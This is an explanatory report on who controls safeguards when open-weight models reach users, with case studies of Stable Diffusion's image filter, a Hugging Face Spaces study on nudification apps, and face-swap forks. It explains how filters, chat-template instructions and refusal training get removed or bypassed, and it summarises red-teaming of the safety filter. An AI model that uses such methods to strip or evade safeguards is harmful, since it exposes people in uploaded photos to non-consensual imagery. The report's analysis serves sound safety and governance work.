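# Who decides the safeguards when open-weight AI models reach users through community software

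## How an open-weight model reaches a user, and where its safeguards sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Developers that publish weights often publish safeguards too, which are measures inside the model or around it that are intended to stop it from producing harmful output. But most people use these models through a chat program or image tool that someone else wrote, and often the copy they use has been compressed or altered. Everyone who handled that copy before it reached the user had a chance to keep, change or remove a safeguard.

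With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests to them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to releases that include weights, data and code without restrictions. "Open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open source", because most developers hold back the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the usual definition of open source. Nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without that recipe, but the weights alone are enough to repurpose it. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to weights as the part that matters most for governance.

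Open models are now only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

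Open-weight models seem to lag further behind the frontier on some skills, including cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for a newer model. Estimates also depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that drew on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months where the test questions were private and four to six where they were public. Three to seven months is a fair summary of the 2026 estimates, though it may understate the lag somewhat.

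The largest open models need far more memory than a home computer has. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collection includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail frontier models by a year or less. AISI sees this lag as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards.

### From the developer to the user

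Wren is an invented chat model with eight billion parameters, made by an invented company called Alder. Alder chooses the training data and trains Wren to decline certain requests. It picks a licence, which may contain use restrictions (terms that forbid certain uses). It also writes a chat template, the rule that formats a conversation as the model's input text.

Safeguards can sit in the chat template. A language model only continues a sequence of text, so the template has to mark where the user's message begins and ends and where the system prompt goes. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of a system prompt that tells a model to answer in the style of a pirate. The template puts that instruction before the user's question, each behind its own marker, and the model replies in pirate style. An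 instruction to refuse dangerous requests reaches the model in the same way, as text ahead of the user's message. The markers have to match those used in training, or the model performs drastically worse.

Alder may also publish a filter, a separate program or small model that checks what goes into Wren and what comes out. Alder uploads the whole collection to a host, a site that stores and distributes models or code. Hugging Face, the central host for open models, held more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues.

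Once people have downloaded Wren, Alder can publish a corrected version, but it cannot take back the original or make anyone switch. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version for everyone. It cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

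Suppose next that a modifier downloads Wren, trains it further on court judgments and publishes the result. This is a variant, a modified version published by someone other than the developer. The modifier can change Wren's weights, and with them its tendency to refuse requests. This can happen by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through small, seemingly harmless changes, which standard evaluations often failed to flag. Other people do it on purpose and publish uncensored variants, modified to refuse fewer requests or none. Thousands of these are in circulation.

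A later user who wants to know how Wren was changed must rely largely on what the modifier reports. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the uploader enters a variant's licence and its base model, the model it started from. The site infers how the variant relates to the base model (further training, an add-on file, a merger of several models, or a compressed copy), but the uploader can also set this by hand.

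The court-judgment version of Wren is still too big for many laptops. At 16 bits per weight, its eight billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes. A redistributor, someone who repackages a model without meaning to change its behaviour, quantises it by storing each weight in about 4 bits, which shrinks the file to roughly 4 gigabytes. Many redistributors use a format called GGUF, which packs everything into one file. According to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, that includes the chat template and, since a recent addition to the format, the recommended settings for choosing each next word. The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, also recommends, but does not require, fields for the licence and the name of whoever quantised the model.

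A redistributor can change a safeguard without changing the model's weights. Debian's manual lists a standard tool that copies a GGUF file with new metadata, including a new chat template. The template is a small program that can insert its own text. The one for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, and few users are likely to read it.

The file then enters a registry, a catalogue from which a runtime downloads models by name. The runtime is the program that loads the weights and computes the output. Whoever controls the registry entry for "wren" decides whether everyone who types that name gets Alder's original or the legal variant, at which level of quantisation, and with which template.

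The front-end sits above the runtime and is the software through which a person uses the model, such as a web interface, a desktop program or a chat app. Its maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter the project, set the defaults, including the system prompt, the model that appears first in the menu and whether a filter runs. If the code is open, anyone who dislikes those choices can fork the project, which means copying it and developing the copy separately. The fork can run the same model file with different safeguards.

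The user, at the end of the chain, has every piece on one machine and could alter any of them. In practice the defaults matter a great deal, because many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues observe. If Wren then causes harm, it is hard to say who is accountable. Casper and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the many stages of modification and redistribution, often in different jurisdictions, and Bengio and colleagues leave the question open.

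### Six places for a safeguard

The table sets out where a safeguard for a model like Wren can sit.

| Place | Example | Who can change it | Does it travel with a copy of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Training to refuse; harmful material left out of the training data | The developer before release; afterwards anyone with a copy and the means to retrain or edit it | Yes, until someone modifies the copy. Quantisation alters the numbers slightly |
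| System prompt and chat template | A standing instruction to decline certain requests | The developer, modifier, redistributor, registry, front-end maintainer or user | The template usually does, in the same file or beside it. A system prompt set in a front-end does not |
| Outside filter | A program that blocks certain prompts or images | Whoever controls the software that runs the model | No. Someone has to ship it and switch it on |
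| Licence | A ban on using the model to harass people | The developer sets the terms; others can omit or mislabel the text | Only if each person who republishes the model includes it |
| Host's rules | A ban on models made for a harmful purpose | The host | No. They cover copies on that site |
| Law | A ban on offering a certain kind of tool | Legislators, with regulators and courts applying it | No. It binds people and companies within its territory |

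Safeguards in the weights are the hardest to lose by neglect, because only they are part of what the model computes. They can still be removed. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for someone who has the weights, and training that resists modification is its own field of research. A safety instruction in the template is even more fragile, because it can be replaced by editing text, and five parties besides the developer can do that.

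The licence, the host's rules and the law apply to people rather than to the model, so they can reach someone who has stripped out every technical safeguard, but only if somebody finds out and has the power to act. For licences, that condition is often not met. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence expressly forbade it. A host has more control because it can take a file down. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but a determined one can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. Lawmakers face the same limit after release. Özcan and colleagues read the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models as recognising that developers can hardly monitor misuse of open weights, and as focusing on what developers should do about safeguards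 before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

### Filters that anyone can switch off

Filters outside the model provide much of the protection for closed models. The customer's request goes to the company's servers, where a filter checks it before it reaches the model, and a second check may follow before the answer goes back. The customer has no direct access to the model, so the only way to get past the filter is to make it miss something it should block.

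For an open-weight model, that arrangement sits on the user's own computer. The weights and a runtime are enough to produce an answer. The filter is a separate component that the surrounding software calls before or after the model runs, so whoever controls that software decides whether to use it. Leaving the filter out requires no retraining or special hardware and does not make the model less capable. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that safeguards of this kind "can be trivially disabled". Partly for this reason, Casper and colleagues leave content filters off their list of research problems specific to open-weight models.

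Developers of closed models can also monitor users for misuse and ban offenders, but both require control over access, as AISI notes in its work on cyberattacks. A company that offers Wren as an online service has that control over its own customers, but not over people who download the model instead.

AISI still considers filters released alongside open weights useful, for three reasons. The first is that they can prevent accidental harm. A teenager who asks an image tool for a beach scene and gets nudity did not want it and has no reason to look for the setting that allows it. A filter that is on by default can protect such users even if it is easy to remove.

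Downstream developers can also build the filters into their products. Without them, a small firm making a homework helper from Wren would have to write and test its own checks or release the product with none. The firm has a reason to keep the filter because it has customers and a reputation to lose. Someone using a private copy may not have that reason.

The remaining reason is that a filter protects against people who would misuse the model but do not know how to change the software. AISI gives no figure for how many of these people a filter stops, and its researchers' best guess is that the most important techniques include curating the training data and audits in which the auditor has full access to the model. The argument for filters is plausible, but it assumes that each would-be misuser has to disable the filter personally. One person with the skill can publish a front-end or a package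 without the filter, and an unskilled user then only has to pick that version from a list. A removable filter's protection against deliberate misuse therefore depends heavily on which versions maintainers, redistributors and hosts make easy to find.

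## Stable Diffusion's image filter, from the 2022 release to the demo apps of 2026

Stable Diffusion generates images from a typed description, called a prompt. Stability AI, a London company, publicly released the model's weights on 22 August 2022, when most comparable generators were closed, partly because their developers thought an open release too risky. The release included a filter separate from the model, called the safety checker, which examines each finished picture and blanks it if it seems sexual. Other programmers have since kept the filter, deleted it, lost it while rewriting the code, or put it back.

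Stability AI announced a limited release of Stable Diffusion for researchers on 10 August. The developers added the filter to the code only three days before the public release, as Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) note in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. They published the filter's code without documentation, so Rando and colleagues had to read the code to work out what the filter did.

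### How the safety checker works

The filter relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Its training brings the embedding of a picture close to that of a fitting caption, so a photograph of a horse ends up near the words "a horse". The filter measures closeness by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings, here x and c:

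similarity(x, c) = (x · c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖)

The program multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results to get the top of the fraction. It then divides by the lengths of both embeddings, so that only their directions count. Embeddings that point the same way score 1, and those at right angles score 0.

The filter stores 17 embeddings, one for each concept the developers wanted to block, and a similarity threshold for each. After Stable Diffusion generates an image, CLIP computes the image's embedding and the filter compares it with all 17. If any similarity is above its threshold, the user gets a black image.

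This example uses invented numbers, and three per embedding instead of 768. Suppose a stored concept has the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 0.19. A picture of a lighthouse has the embedding (0.96, 0.28, 0). Both embeddings have length 1, so their similarity is 0 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.168. This is below 0.19, so the user sees the lighthouse. A nude with the embedding (0.96, 0, 0.28) scores 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224, so the filter blanks it. The real thresholds, from 0.18 to 0.22, look low because even a picture and a good caption for it rarely score anywhere near 1 in CLIP.

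Three further embeddings, the "special care concepts", can make the filter stricter. If a picture is similar enough to any of them, all 17 thresholds drop by 0.01. In the invented example, a picture that scored 0.185 would normally pass because the threshold is 0.19. If it also resembled a special care concept, the threshold would drop to 0.18 and the filter would blank it.

### What the filter covers and what it misses

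The code contained the embeddings of the blocked concepts but not the words they encoded. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running a long list of candidates through CLIP and looking for matches. They identified 15 of the 17 exactly and came close on the other two. After they published, someone pointed them to a plain list of the concepts in an obscure repository of LAION, the nonprofit that compiled Stable Diffusion's training data, which confirmed that the method had worked. All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, and the three special care concepts describe children.

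The filter therefore did not block violence or gore, even in pictures of children. It also did not restrict realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited in its own generator at the time. The filter does not check whether the person in a picture exists or has agreed to appear in it, so it can help against nudification (the use of AI to make intimate images of a real person without consent) only by blocking nudity in general.

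The filter still let explicit pictures through about half the time with one of the prompts that Rando and colleagues tried. It also blocked harmless pictures. When they asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 results, none of them explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". For some reason, CLIP places pictures of Trump close to one of the blocked concepts. The filter also blocked some abstract images, a few of which matched a special care concept. The researchers say they did not evaluate the filter exhaustively, so these examples do not establish its overall error rate.

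Rando and colleagues reported their findings to the Stable Diffusion team and to the researchers who had added the model to Hugging Face's software. The developers agreed that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues considered this reason valid but thought the secrecy did more harm than good. A company that built a children's drawing app on Stable Diffusion could not have learned from any documentation that it needed a separate check for gore.

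### Four projects and their defaults

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image generators, includes the code for the safety checker. With the original Stable Diffusion models, the library runs the filter unless the programmer turns it off. A programmer who loads one of these models without the filter sees a warning that recommends keeping it on in anything open to the public. This default reaches other people only through the apps that programmers build with Diffusers. The default also depends on the model's publisher packaging a checker with the weights, and many newer image models come without one.

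Many people who ran Stable Diffusion at home used a front-end known by its developer's handle, AUTOMATIC1111. It runs in a browser and offers the model's settings as menus and sliders. Around the end of 2022, the developer deleted the safety checker from the core program in a code change titled *remove NSFW filter and its dependency*. (NSFW, short for "not safe for work", usually refers to sexual material.) In the message attached to the change, the developer directed anyone who still wanted the filter to the extensions section, where users can install optional additions.

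The deleted lines show that the filter had been a checkbox in the settings, unticked by default. Removing it therefore changed nothing for people who had never opened the settings, since they were already getting unfiltered pictures. People who wanted the filter now had to find and install an extension instead of ticking a box. That extension contains nearly the same code as the deleted file and replaces blocked pictures with black squares.

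AUTOMATIC gave no reason beyond the title. The "dependency" was Diffusers, which the change also removed from the program's list of required packages. The same change added a general hook that lets any extension process finished pictures, which the filter then used. AUTOMATIC may have seen no point in making everyone install a large library for an option that was off by default, or may have disliked the filter, but the code does not show which.

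ComfyUI, another popular front-end, has users build an image by connecting boxes that each do one step of the work. The standard boxes do not include a safety checker, and ComfyUI's maintainers do not appear to have published a reason. A user who wants a checker has to install and connect a box written by someone outside the project. This leaves users in much the same position as with AUTOMATIC1111 after the deletion.

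AI Horde, by contrast, restored its filter after losing it. On this network, volunteers lend their graphics cards to strangers. One person sends a prompt, a volunteer's computer (called a worker) makes the picture, and the network passes it back. The project lost the filter when it moved to new worker software, and dbzer0's *NSFW filter is back!* announced the repair. The post tells volunteers that they no longer have a reason to stay on the old software, which implies that some had stayed because the new version lacked the filter.

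Volunteers who did not want their machines to make sexual pictures could have the filter block them. Others allowed sexual pictures in general but listed words that would switch the filter on, for subjects they thought had no place in pornography. The filter takes up memory on the graphics card, so dbzer0 advised volunteers whose workers began to crash to reduce the load or drop a second model.

The same post introduced a check on prompts. If a prompt contains word combinations that might lead to what dbzer0 calls "completely unethical" images, the network flags the sender's account and IP address and logs the request. dbzer0 admitted that the detection was imperfect and hoped that the logging would also make people think twice. AI Horde can monitor its users this way because every request passes through a central service.

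These projects probably differ more because of who sends the prompt than because of their maintainers' attitudes to sexual images. Someone using AUTOMATIC1111 or ComfyUI at home normally chooses the prompt and receives the picture, so the filter mainly protects that person from unexpected images. An AI Horde volunteer processes strangers' prompts, and any illegal picture would come from the volunteer's own machine. This gave the volunteers, whom dbzer0 needed, a personal reason to want the filter back.

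### Stability AI changes the training data

Stability AI took a different approach with Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, by removing sexual images from the training data so that the model would not learn to make them. Fortune (2023) linked the company's changes to reports that users were making nude pictures inspired by celebrities. Rando and colleagues had argued in October that carefully selecting the training data would probably prevent unsafe uses much more effectively than any output filter.

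Many users were angry. Some wanted to make nudes, including artistic ones. Others complained that version 2.0 was worse at imitating living artists' styles and celebrities' faces, although this was largely due to a separate change, a new component for interpreting prompts. Version 2.0 also drew ordinary people less well. Stability AI had used an automatic classifier with a strict cut-off to remove sexual images from the training data, and it had also removed a great many harmless photographs of people, leaving the model fewer to learn from. About two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a looser cut-off, citing this problem as a reason.

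A filter on the training data also has false positives, and they are harder to notice. When the safety checker blocks a picture of a man in a swimsuit, the user sees a black square and knows what happened. But if a classifier removes thousands of such pictures before training, every user gets a slightly worse model, and changing a setting won't fix it.

Version 2.0 also didn't change the copies of earlier versions already in circulation. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 could still make sexual images, and many people who published variants kept building on 1.5. Something similar has happened with video. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), which draws on the history of image generators, traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video online to a small number of models. One is the Wan 2.x family, whose variants spread largely through a few sites such as Civitai. If people who want sexual material settle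 on whichever models produce it most easily, one developer's decision to remove sexual images from its training data protects the public only to the extent that those people lack a good alternative, and in 2022 they could still use Stability AI's own earlier model.

The company also continued to cite its filter in public. Its spokesperson, Motez Bishara, told Fortune that the filter combined keywords with image recognition and returned a blurred picture. The safety checker in the 2022 release reads no keywords and returns a black picture, so Bishara may have been describing the company's own online service. Fortune pointed out that users could alter the public code. Bishara also cited the licence, which prohibits illegal and immoral uses and, according to the company, applies to other people's apps.

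### The demo apps of 2026

Nearly four years after its release, the safety checker appeared in a study of Hugging Face's Spaces. A Space is a small app that lets a visitor run a model in the browser, free and without installing anything. Hugging Face hosted about 1.5 million of them in July 2026. The developer of a Space writes its code and decides whether it includes a filter. The visitor cannot change that code, as they could with a program on their own computer.

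In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) asked how many of these apps had safeguards, what the models behind them could do, and what visitors wanted from them. Both work with AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They then had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of every one that produces images or video and look for checks on inputs or outputs.

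The researchers reviewed nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. Only 3% of them, or about 15 apps, showed any sign of a check on the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. Most of those 15 used Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which its own developers had conceded in 2022 was far from perfect.

A missing filter does little harm if the model cannot make explicit pictures anyway, so Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind the top nine image-editing Spaces in Hugging Face's default ranking. They gave each model a picture of a person and one short, direct instruction to undress the person. They used an AI-generated picture to avoid harming anyone, and no tricks to get around safeguards. Seven of the nine models complied.

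For the last part of the study, the researchers published decoy image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, the decoys received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. The researchers used Google's Gemma 4 to sort the requests by type and checked a portion of the results by hand. The request counts in the table are approximate because they were calculated from the published percentages.

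| Type of request | Published share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person is a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 |
| Sexual and aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable person, such as a celebrity | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

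The remaining 27% were everyday jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old picture. Few requests concerned recognisable people, although celebrities dominate the news about sexual deepfakes. Most concerned people the researchers did not recognise, and it is unclear how many of them were real and how many were AI-generated.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to review the code, and they acknowledge that it may have misclassified some Spaces. They give no error rate for that model or for the one that sorted the requests. They did not examine private or restricted-access Spaces, and they note that Hugging Face's moderation may have changed since.

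An app's code also doesn't reveal filters that run elsewhere. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) points out that the host, the model's publisher, the app's developer and the company whose servers run the model may all be different parties. A Space might forward pictures to an outside service that has its own filter, so the true share of apps with some protection could be higher than 3%. But seven of the nine models behind leading apps undressed a person when asked in a small test that used a single instruction, which suggests that strong safeguards are uncommon. TechRepublic notes that the test does not show that every model on Hugging Face is unsafe.

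The researchers call the 73% share of sexual requests a lower bound, because they did not advertise their decoys as sexual and openly sexual apps would presumably attract a larger share. That claim seems too strong. To protect users' privacy, they recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they could not tell how many people made the requests. Everyone who used a decoy got an error message, and someone who badly wanted a picture may have reworded the request and tried again several times. If each person with a sexual request sent five versions of it and everyone else sent one request, about 35% of users would have made sexual requests.

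The figure also reflects a selection effect. Many polished programs can remove a background, but they often refuse to undress people, so users who want that have a reason to try an unfamiliar demo app. The figure therefore describes the visitors that an unmoderated image editor attracts, not people who edit pictures in general. Those visitors are still the relevant group for a host deciding how to treat such apps. Even assuming five tries each, about 160 separate sexual attempts reached a few unknown apps in a week, and some involved children.

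AI Forensics' two documents give slightly different figures for that last group. The follow-up note, Bouchaud and Faddoul's *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (2026), reports that up to 4.5% of all requests targeted children, while the figures in the original study imply 4.9%. ("NCII" stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.) The difference is about four requests and does not affect the conclusion.

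### Hugging Face's reply and the dispute over what is feasible

The researchers told Hugging Face about their findings before publication and took some of its comments into account. According to a copy of the WIRED article that broke the story, the company did not answer numerous questions about its moderation, and some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after the magazine got in touch, though it is unclear whether that was the reason. The company's content policy already forbade sexual content made without explicit consent.

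On 30 July, two days after publication, Senator Margaret Hassan sent Hugging Face's chief executive a letter, which the Joint Economic Committee published. Citing WIRED, Hassan wrote that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools used safeguards and was working on it. It had also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried to do so, how many apps it had removed, and how a person depicted in such an image could report it. She set a deadline of 20 August, but Hugging Face does not appear to have published an answer. According to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator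 Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content.

Whether platform-wide filtering is possible depends on what counts as filtering. Developers can write almost any code in a Space, so a host that wanted to check every picture would have to know where in each program the picture appears. Others made the same objection after the study came out. Bouchaud and Faddoul answered it in August with a different method, which tests the apps instead of watching their traffic.

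Their system sends a picture of a person to an image-editing Space. One program then compares the faces in the original and edited pictures to see whether the person is still recognisable, and another checks the result for sexual content. If the person is recognisable and the result is sexual, the app can undress an arbitrary person. Automating this test requires a standard interface to each Space. Gradio, a popular framework for building demo apps, provides one, and 83% of the 55 image-editing Spaces that were "trending" on Hugging Face ran on it. By August the system had found several Spaces that could undress people.

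Bouchaud and Faddoul list some weaknesses of the method. The cut-off for calling two faces the same is arbitrary. Nudity detectors miss some of what users asked for, such as pictures of fully dressed women in sexualised poses. The method also misses apps that put a celebrity's face into a picture without an uploaded photograph. The note does not give the number of Spaces the system tested or how often it was wrong.

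The August note shows that a small nonprofit could find offending apps automatically within about a week of the original study. A host could do the same with the most popular image editors, even if Hugging Face is right that it cannot scan everything that passes through 1.5 million apps. The host could then hide an offending app from search, take it down or ask its author to add a filter. It would have to repeat the test from time to time, because authors can change their code afterward.

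### False positives and the case for keeping the filter on

The usual complaint about the safety checker, that it blocks legitimate pictures, is fair. The filter cannot tell a life drawing from pornography, and its treatment of Trump in a swimsuit shows that it can fail for reasons no user would guess. It also takes up memory. Someone who makes pictures alone at home, without using photographs of other people, experiences both the filter's drawbacks and its benefits, so it seems reasonable to let that person decide whether to use it. The default still matters there for children and for anyone who would rather not see nudity unexpectedly. AUTOMATIC1111 could have left the checkbox where it was, or ticked it by default, with little inconvenience to those who wanted the filter off.

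On a public image editor, a visitor whose edit is wrongly blocked loses a picture, but when the filter misses an abusive edit, the person harmed is someone in an uploaded photograph who had no say. As an illustration with invented error rates, consider a filter that wrongly blocks 5% of ordinary edits and catches 70% of attempts to undress or sexualise someone. Applied to the requests that the decoys received, it would block about 15 of the 292 ordinary edits and about 460 of the 655 others. For someone making landscapes at home, the same filter would block one picture in twenty without preventing any abuse.

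Some of those 460 requests might have been harmless, because they involved invented people or came from adults editing photographs of themselves. The filter cannot make exceptions for these requests. Comparing faces would not help the adults editing their own photographs, since a face does not show whether the person agreed. A public editor that blocks nudity will turn some of these people away, though they can still run a model on their own computers.

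The objection that anyone can switch off an outside filter is also much weaker for a Space, because a visitor can only look for another Space without one. That is easy at present, since nearly all Spaces lack a filter. Programmers who used the original Stable Diffusion models through Diffusers got the filter unless they removed it, whereas developers of today's Spaces generally have to add one, and about 3% do.

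## Face-swap tools: roop, FaceFusion and their forks

A face-swap program puts one person's face onto another's body in an existing picture or video. If the original is pornographic, the result is an intimate image of a person who never posed for one. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 study in which 96% of the deepfakes found online were pornography made without consent.

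Several popular free face-swap programs descend from roop, which the programmer Somdev Sangwan published on GitHub on 28 May 2023. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, counted 6,742 forks of roop by May 2025. Sangwan built a check against nudity into the program, and everyone who forked it could decide whether to keep the check.

### The check in roop

Roop is a front-end for inswapper_128, a model that InsightFace published for anyone to download. InsightFace is a face-analysis project that also sells commercial licences. Earlier face-swap programs generally needed many pictures of a person and a long training run, but inswapper_128 needs only one photograph. The user picks a photograph and a video and clicks Start. Roop then finds the face in each frame, uses the model to replace it, and puts the frames back together.

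A check against nudity has to be in the program around the model, because the model never receives the part of the frame where any nudity would be. According to InsightFace, the model's input and output are squares of 128 by 128 pixels, and roop fills that square with the face.

Sangwan seems to have added the check after the launch. In a copy of the README (the project's introductory page) dated 29 May, the installation instructions come directly after a demonstration (Sangwan, 2023). A later version has a disclaimer between the two, with instructions for users to get consent from anyone whose face they use and to label the results as deepfakes. It also mentions a built-in check.

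Before swapping faces, roop uses a small separate classifier to estimate the probability that the target picture is explicit, and stops if the estimate is above 85%. For a video, it tests a sample of frames. The high threshold lets most harmless pictures through, but also borderline ones. Like Stable Diffusion's safety checker, the classifier does not take consent into account, and it does not block fakes in which everyone is clothed.

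### Why Sangwan stopped

While Sangwan was taking a break from roop in July and August 2023, a developer with permission to change the project's files directly added what Sangwan later called a "problematic video" to the documentation. Sangwan learned of it two weeks later, when someone got in touch about the project. In a closing notice that survives in a copy of *Roop* on Hugging Face, Sangwan called this "a complete breach of trust" and announced that roop would get no more updates, citing a lack of interest and time to oversee "a software with such ethical issues".

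The check did not help here because the problem was in the documentation and came from someone the project trusted. A small volunteer project may have nobody to notice such a change while its main maintainer is away.

By May 2025 the notice on GitHub was shorter. Sangwan now cited only a lack of interest or time and didn't mention the video or any ethical issues, so a new reader might think a volunteer had simply moved on. One *Roop* fork with four stars (GitHub's bookmarks) still has the long explanation, and another with no stars has the short one.

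Both notices said that people could still use the program, but anyone who wanted new features now had to get them from another project. The disclaimer stayed in place both times, including its claim that the developers had taken "measures to prevent the software from being used for inappropriate content, such as nudity".

### What the forks kept

Sangwan had also made a roop plug-in for AUTOMATIC1111, the Stable Diffusion front-end whose developer had deleted its image filter some months earlier. The plug-in's page, *sd webui roop*, describes it as a separate project based on roop. A programmer known as Gourieff forked the plug-in to make ReActor, which later also ran in ComfyUI. Gourieff also published *ReActor UI*, a desktop program based on roop itself. Kenneth Estanislao's *Deep-Live-Cam*, which swaps faces in live webcam video, credits Sangwan as the original author of its code.

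| Project | Check against nudity | Statement about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Roop plug-in for AUTOMATIC1111 | On | A built-in check blocks inappropriate media |
| ReActor, early version | None | The developers are committed to preventative measures |
| ReActor, later version | On | The same commitment |
| ReActor UI | Optional | A built-in check blocks inappropriate media |
| Deep-Live-Cam | Optional | A built-in check blocks inappropriate media (in a fork's copy of the README) |

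The plug-in brought a nudity filter back to AUTOMATIC1111, though only for face swaps. When the filter blocked a picture, the plug-in returned it with the original face and no explanation. Sangwan told users that if the console showed no errors, the plug-in had either judged the picture explicit or failed to find a face, but someone with a harmless picture could not tell which. Sangwan also warned that the project might shut down or add watermarks "if requested by law". A copy of *roop for StableDiffusion* shows that Sangwan accepted a repair to the plug-in's installer in December 2023, after abandoning roop.

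Gourieff removed the filter from ReActor and advertised its absence, arguing that mature people can judge what is right and that no filter will help with the others. This argument leaves out the person whose face is used, who has no say in whether the user is mature. Gourieff also deleted the sentence about a built-in check but kept the one before it, in which the developers say they are "committed to take preventative measures" against unethical uses. With the filter gone, the only such measure left was a list of things that users agreed not to do.

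ReActor did later add a nudity detector. The project's description, reproduced in ComfyDeploy's *How comfyui-reactor-node works in ComfyUI*, calls the earlier version "blocked" and says the detector was added to comply with GitHub's rules. ReActor needed a host, and nothing suggests that Gourieff's views had changed. SourcePulse's *sd-webui-reactor-sfw* lists a detector for the AUTOMATIC1111 version too. A user's proposal to remove the detection was closed, according to Ecosyste.ms' *gourieff/comfyui-reactor issues and pull requests*.

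The desktop program has "no forced" filter, though users can switch one on. Yet Gourieff kept Sangwan's old disclaimer that a check stops the program from working on nudity, graphic content and war footage. Because the filter is off by default, a parent or employer who read only the disclaimer would be misled.

Copies of Deep-Live-Cam's README show a similar mismatch. A fork's copy of *Deep Live Cam*'s README describes a check that "prevents the program from processing inappropriate media", while another copy lists the filter as a launch option, though the copies may date from different times. The program's ancestry may explain why the filter is optional. The page *hacksider roop-cam Discussions* shows that Estanislao's earlier program was a copy of a roop fork named for NSFW content, so the filter may have disappeared and come back as a setting. In November 2026 Ecosyste.ms still listed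 a nudity classifier among the packages that Deep-Live-Cam uses.

For live video, though, a nudity filter addresses only part of the risk, because impersonating someone on a video call to deceive a relative or a bank does not normally involve nudity.

### FaceFusion's refusal

Henry Ruhs, whom Gourieff credits as the most active contributor to the first roop, went on to lead FaceFusion. FaceFusion has no setting for turning off its NSFW filter. In the project's *FAQ*, the maintainers explain why the program stops after analysing a file: "We don't allow NSFW content due to ethical considerations." They apply this rule to everyone, including adults who want to edit explicit pictures of themselves.

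In 2025 the maintainers made the filter harder to alter. Altered copies circulate anyway.

The owner of a copy can decide the safeguards for everyone who uses it. On Hugging Face, a user called dangitdarnit proposed a change to one copy of FaceFusion, with the description "Allows nsfw." Someone asked how it did so, and the discussion shows no answer, but the copy's owner, leonelhs, merged the change into the program. Anyone who used the copy after that got the owner's choice instead of FaceFusion's, perhaps without knowing that the two differed. leonelhs later merged an undescribed change by ledback to the same file. dangitdarnit also proposed a change to another copy, but it was closed without being merged.

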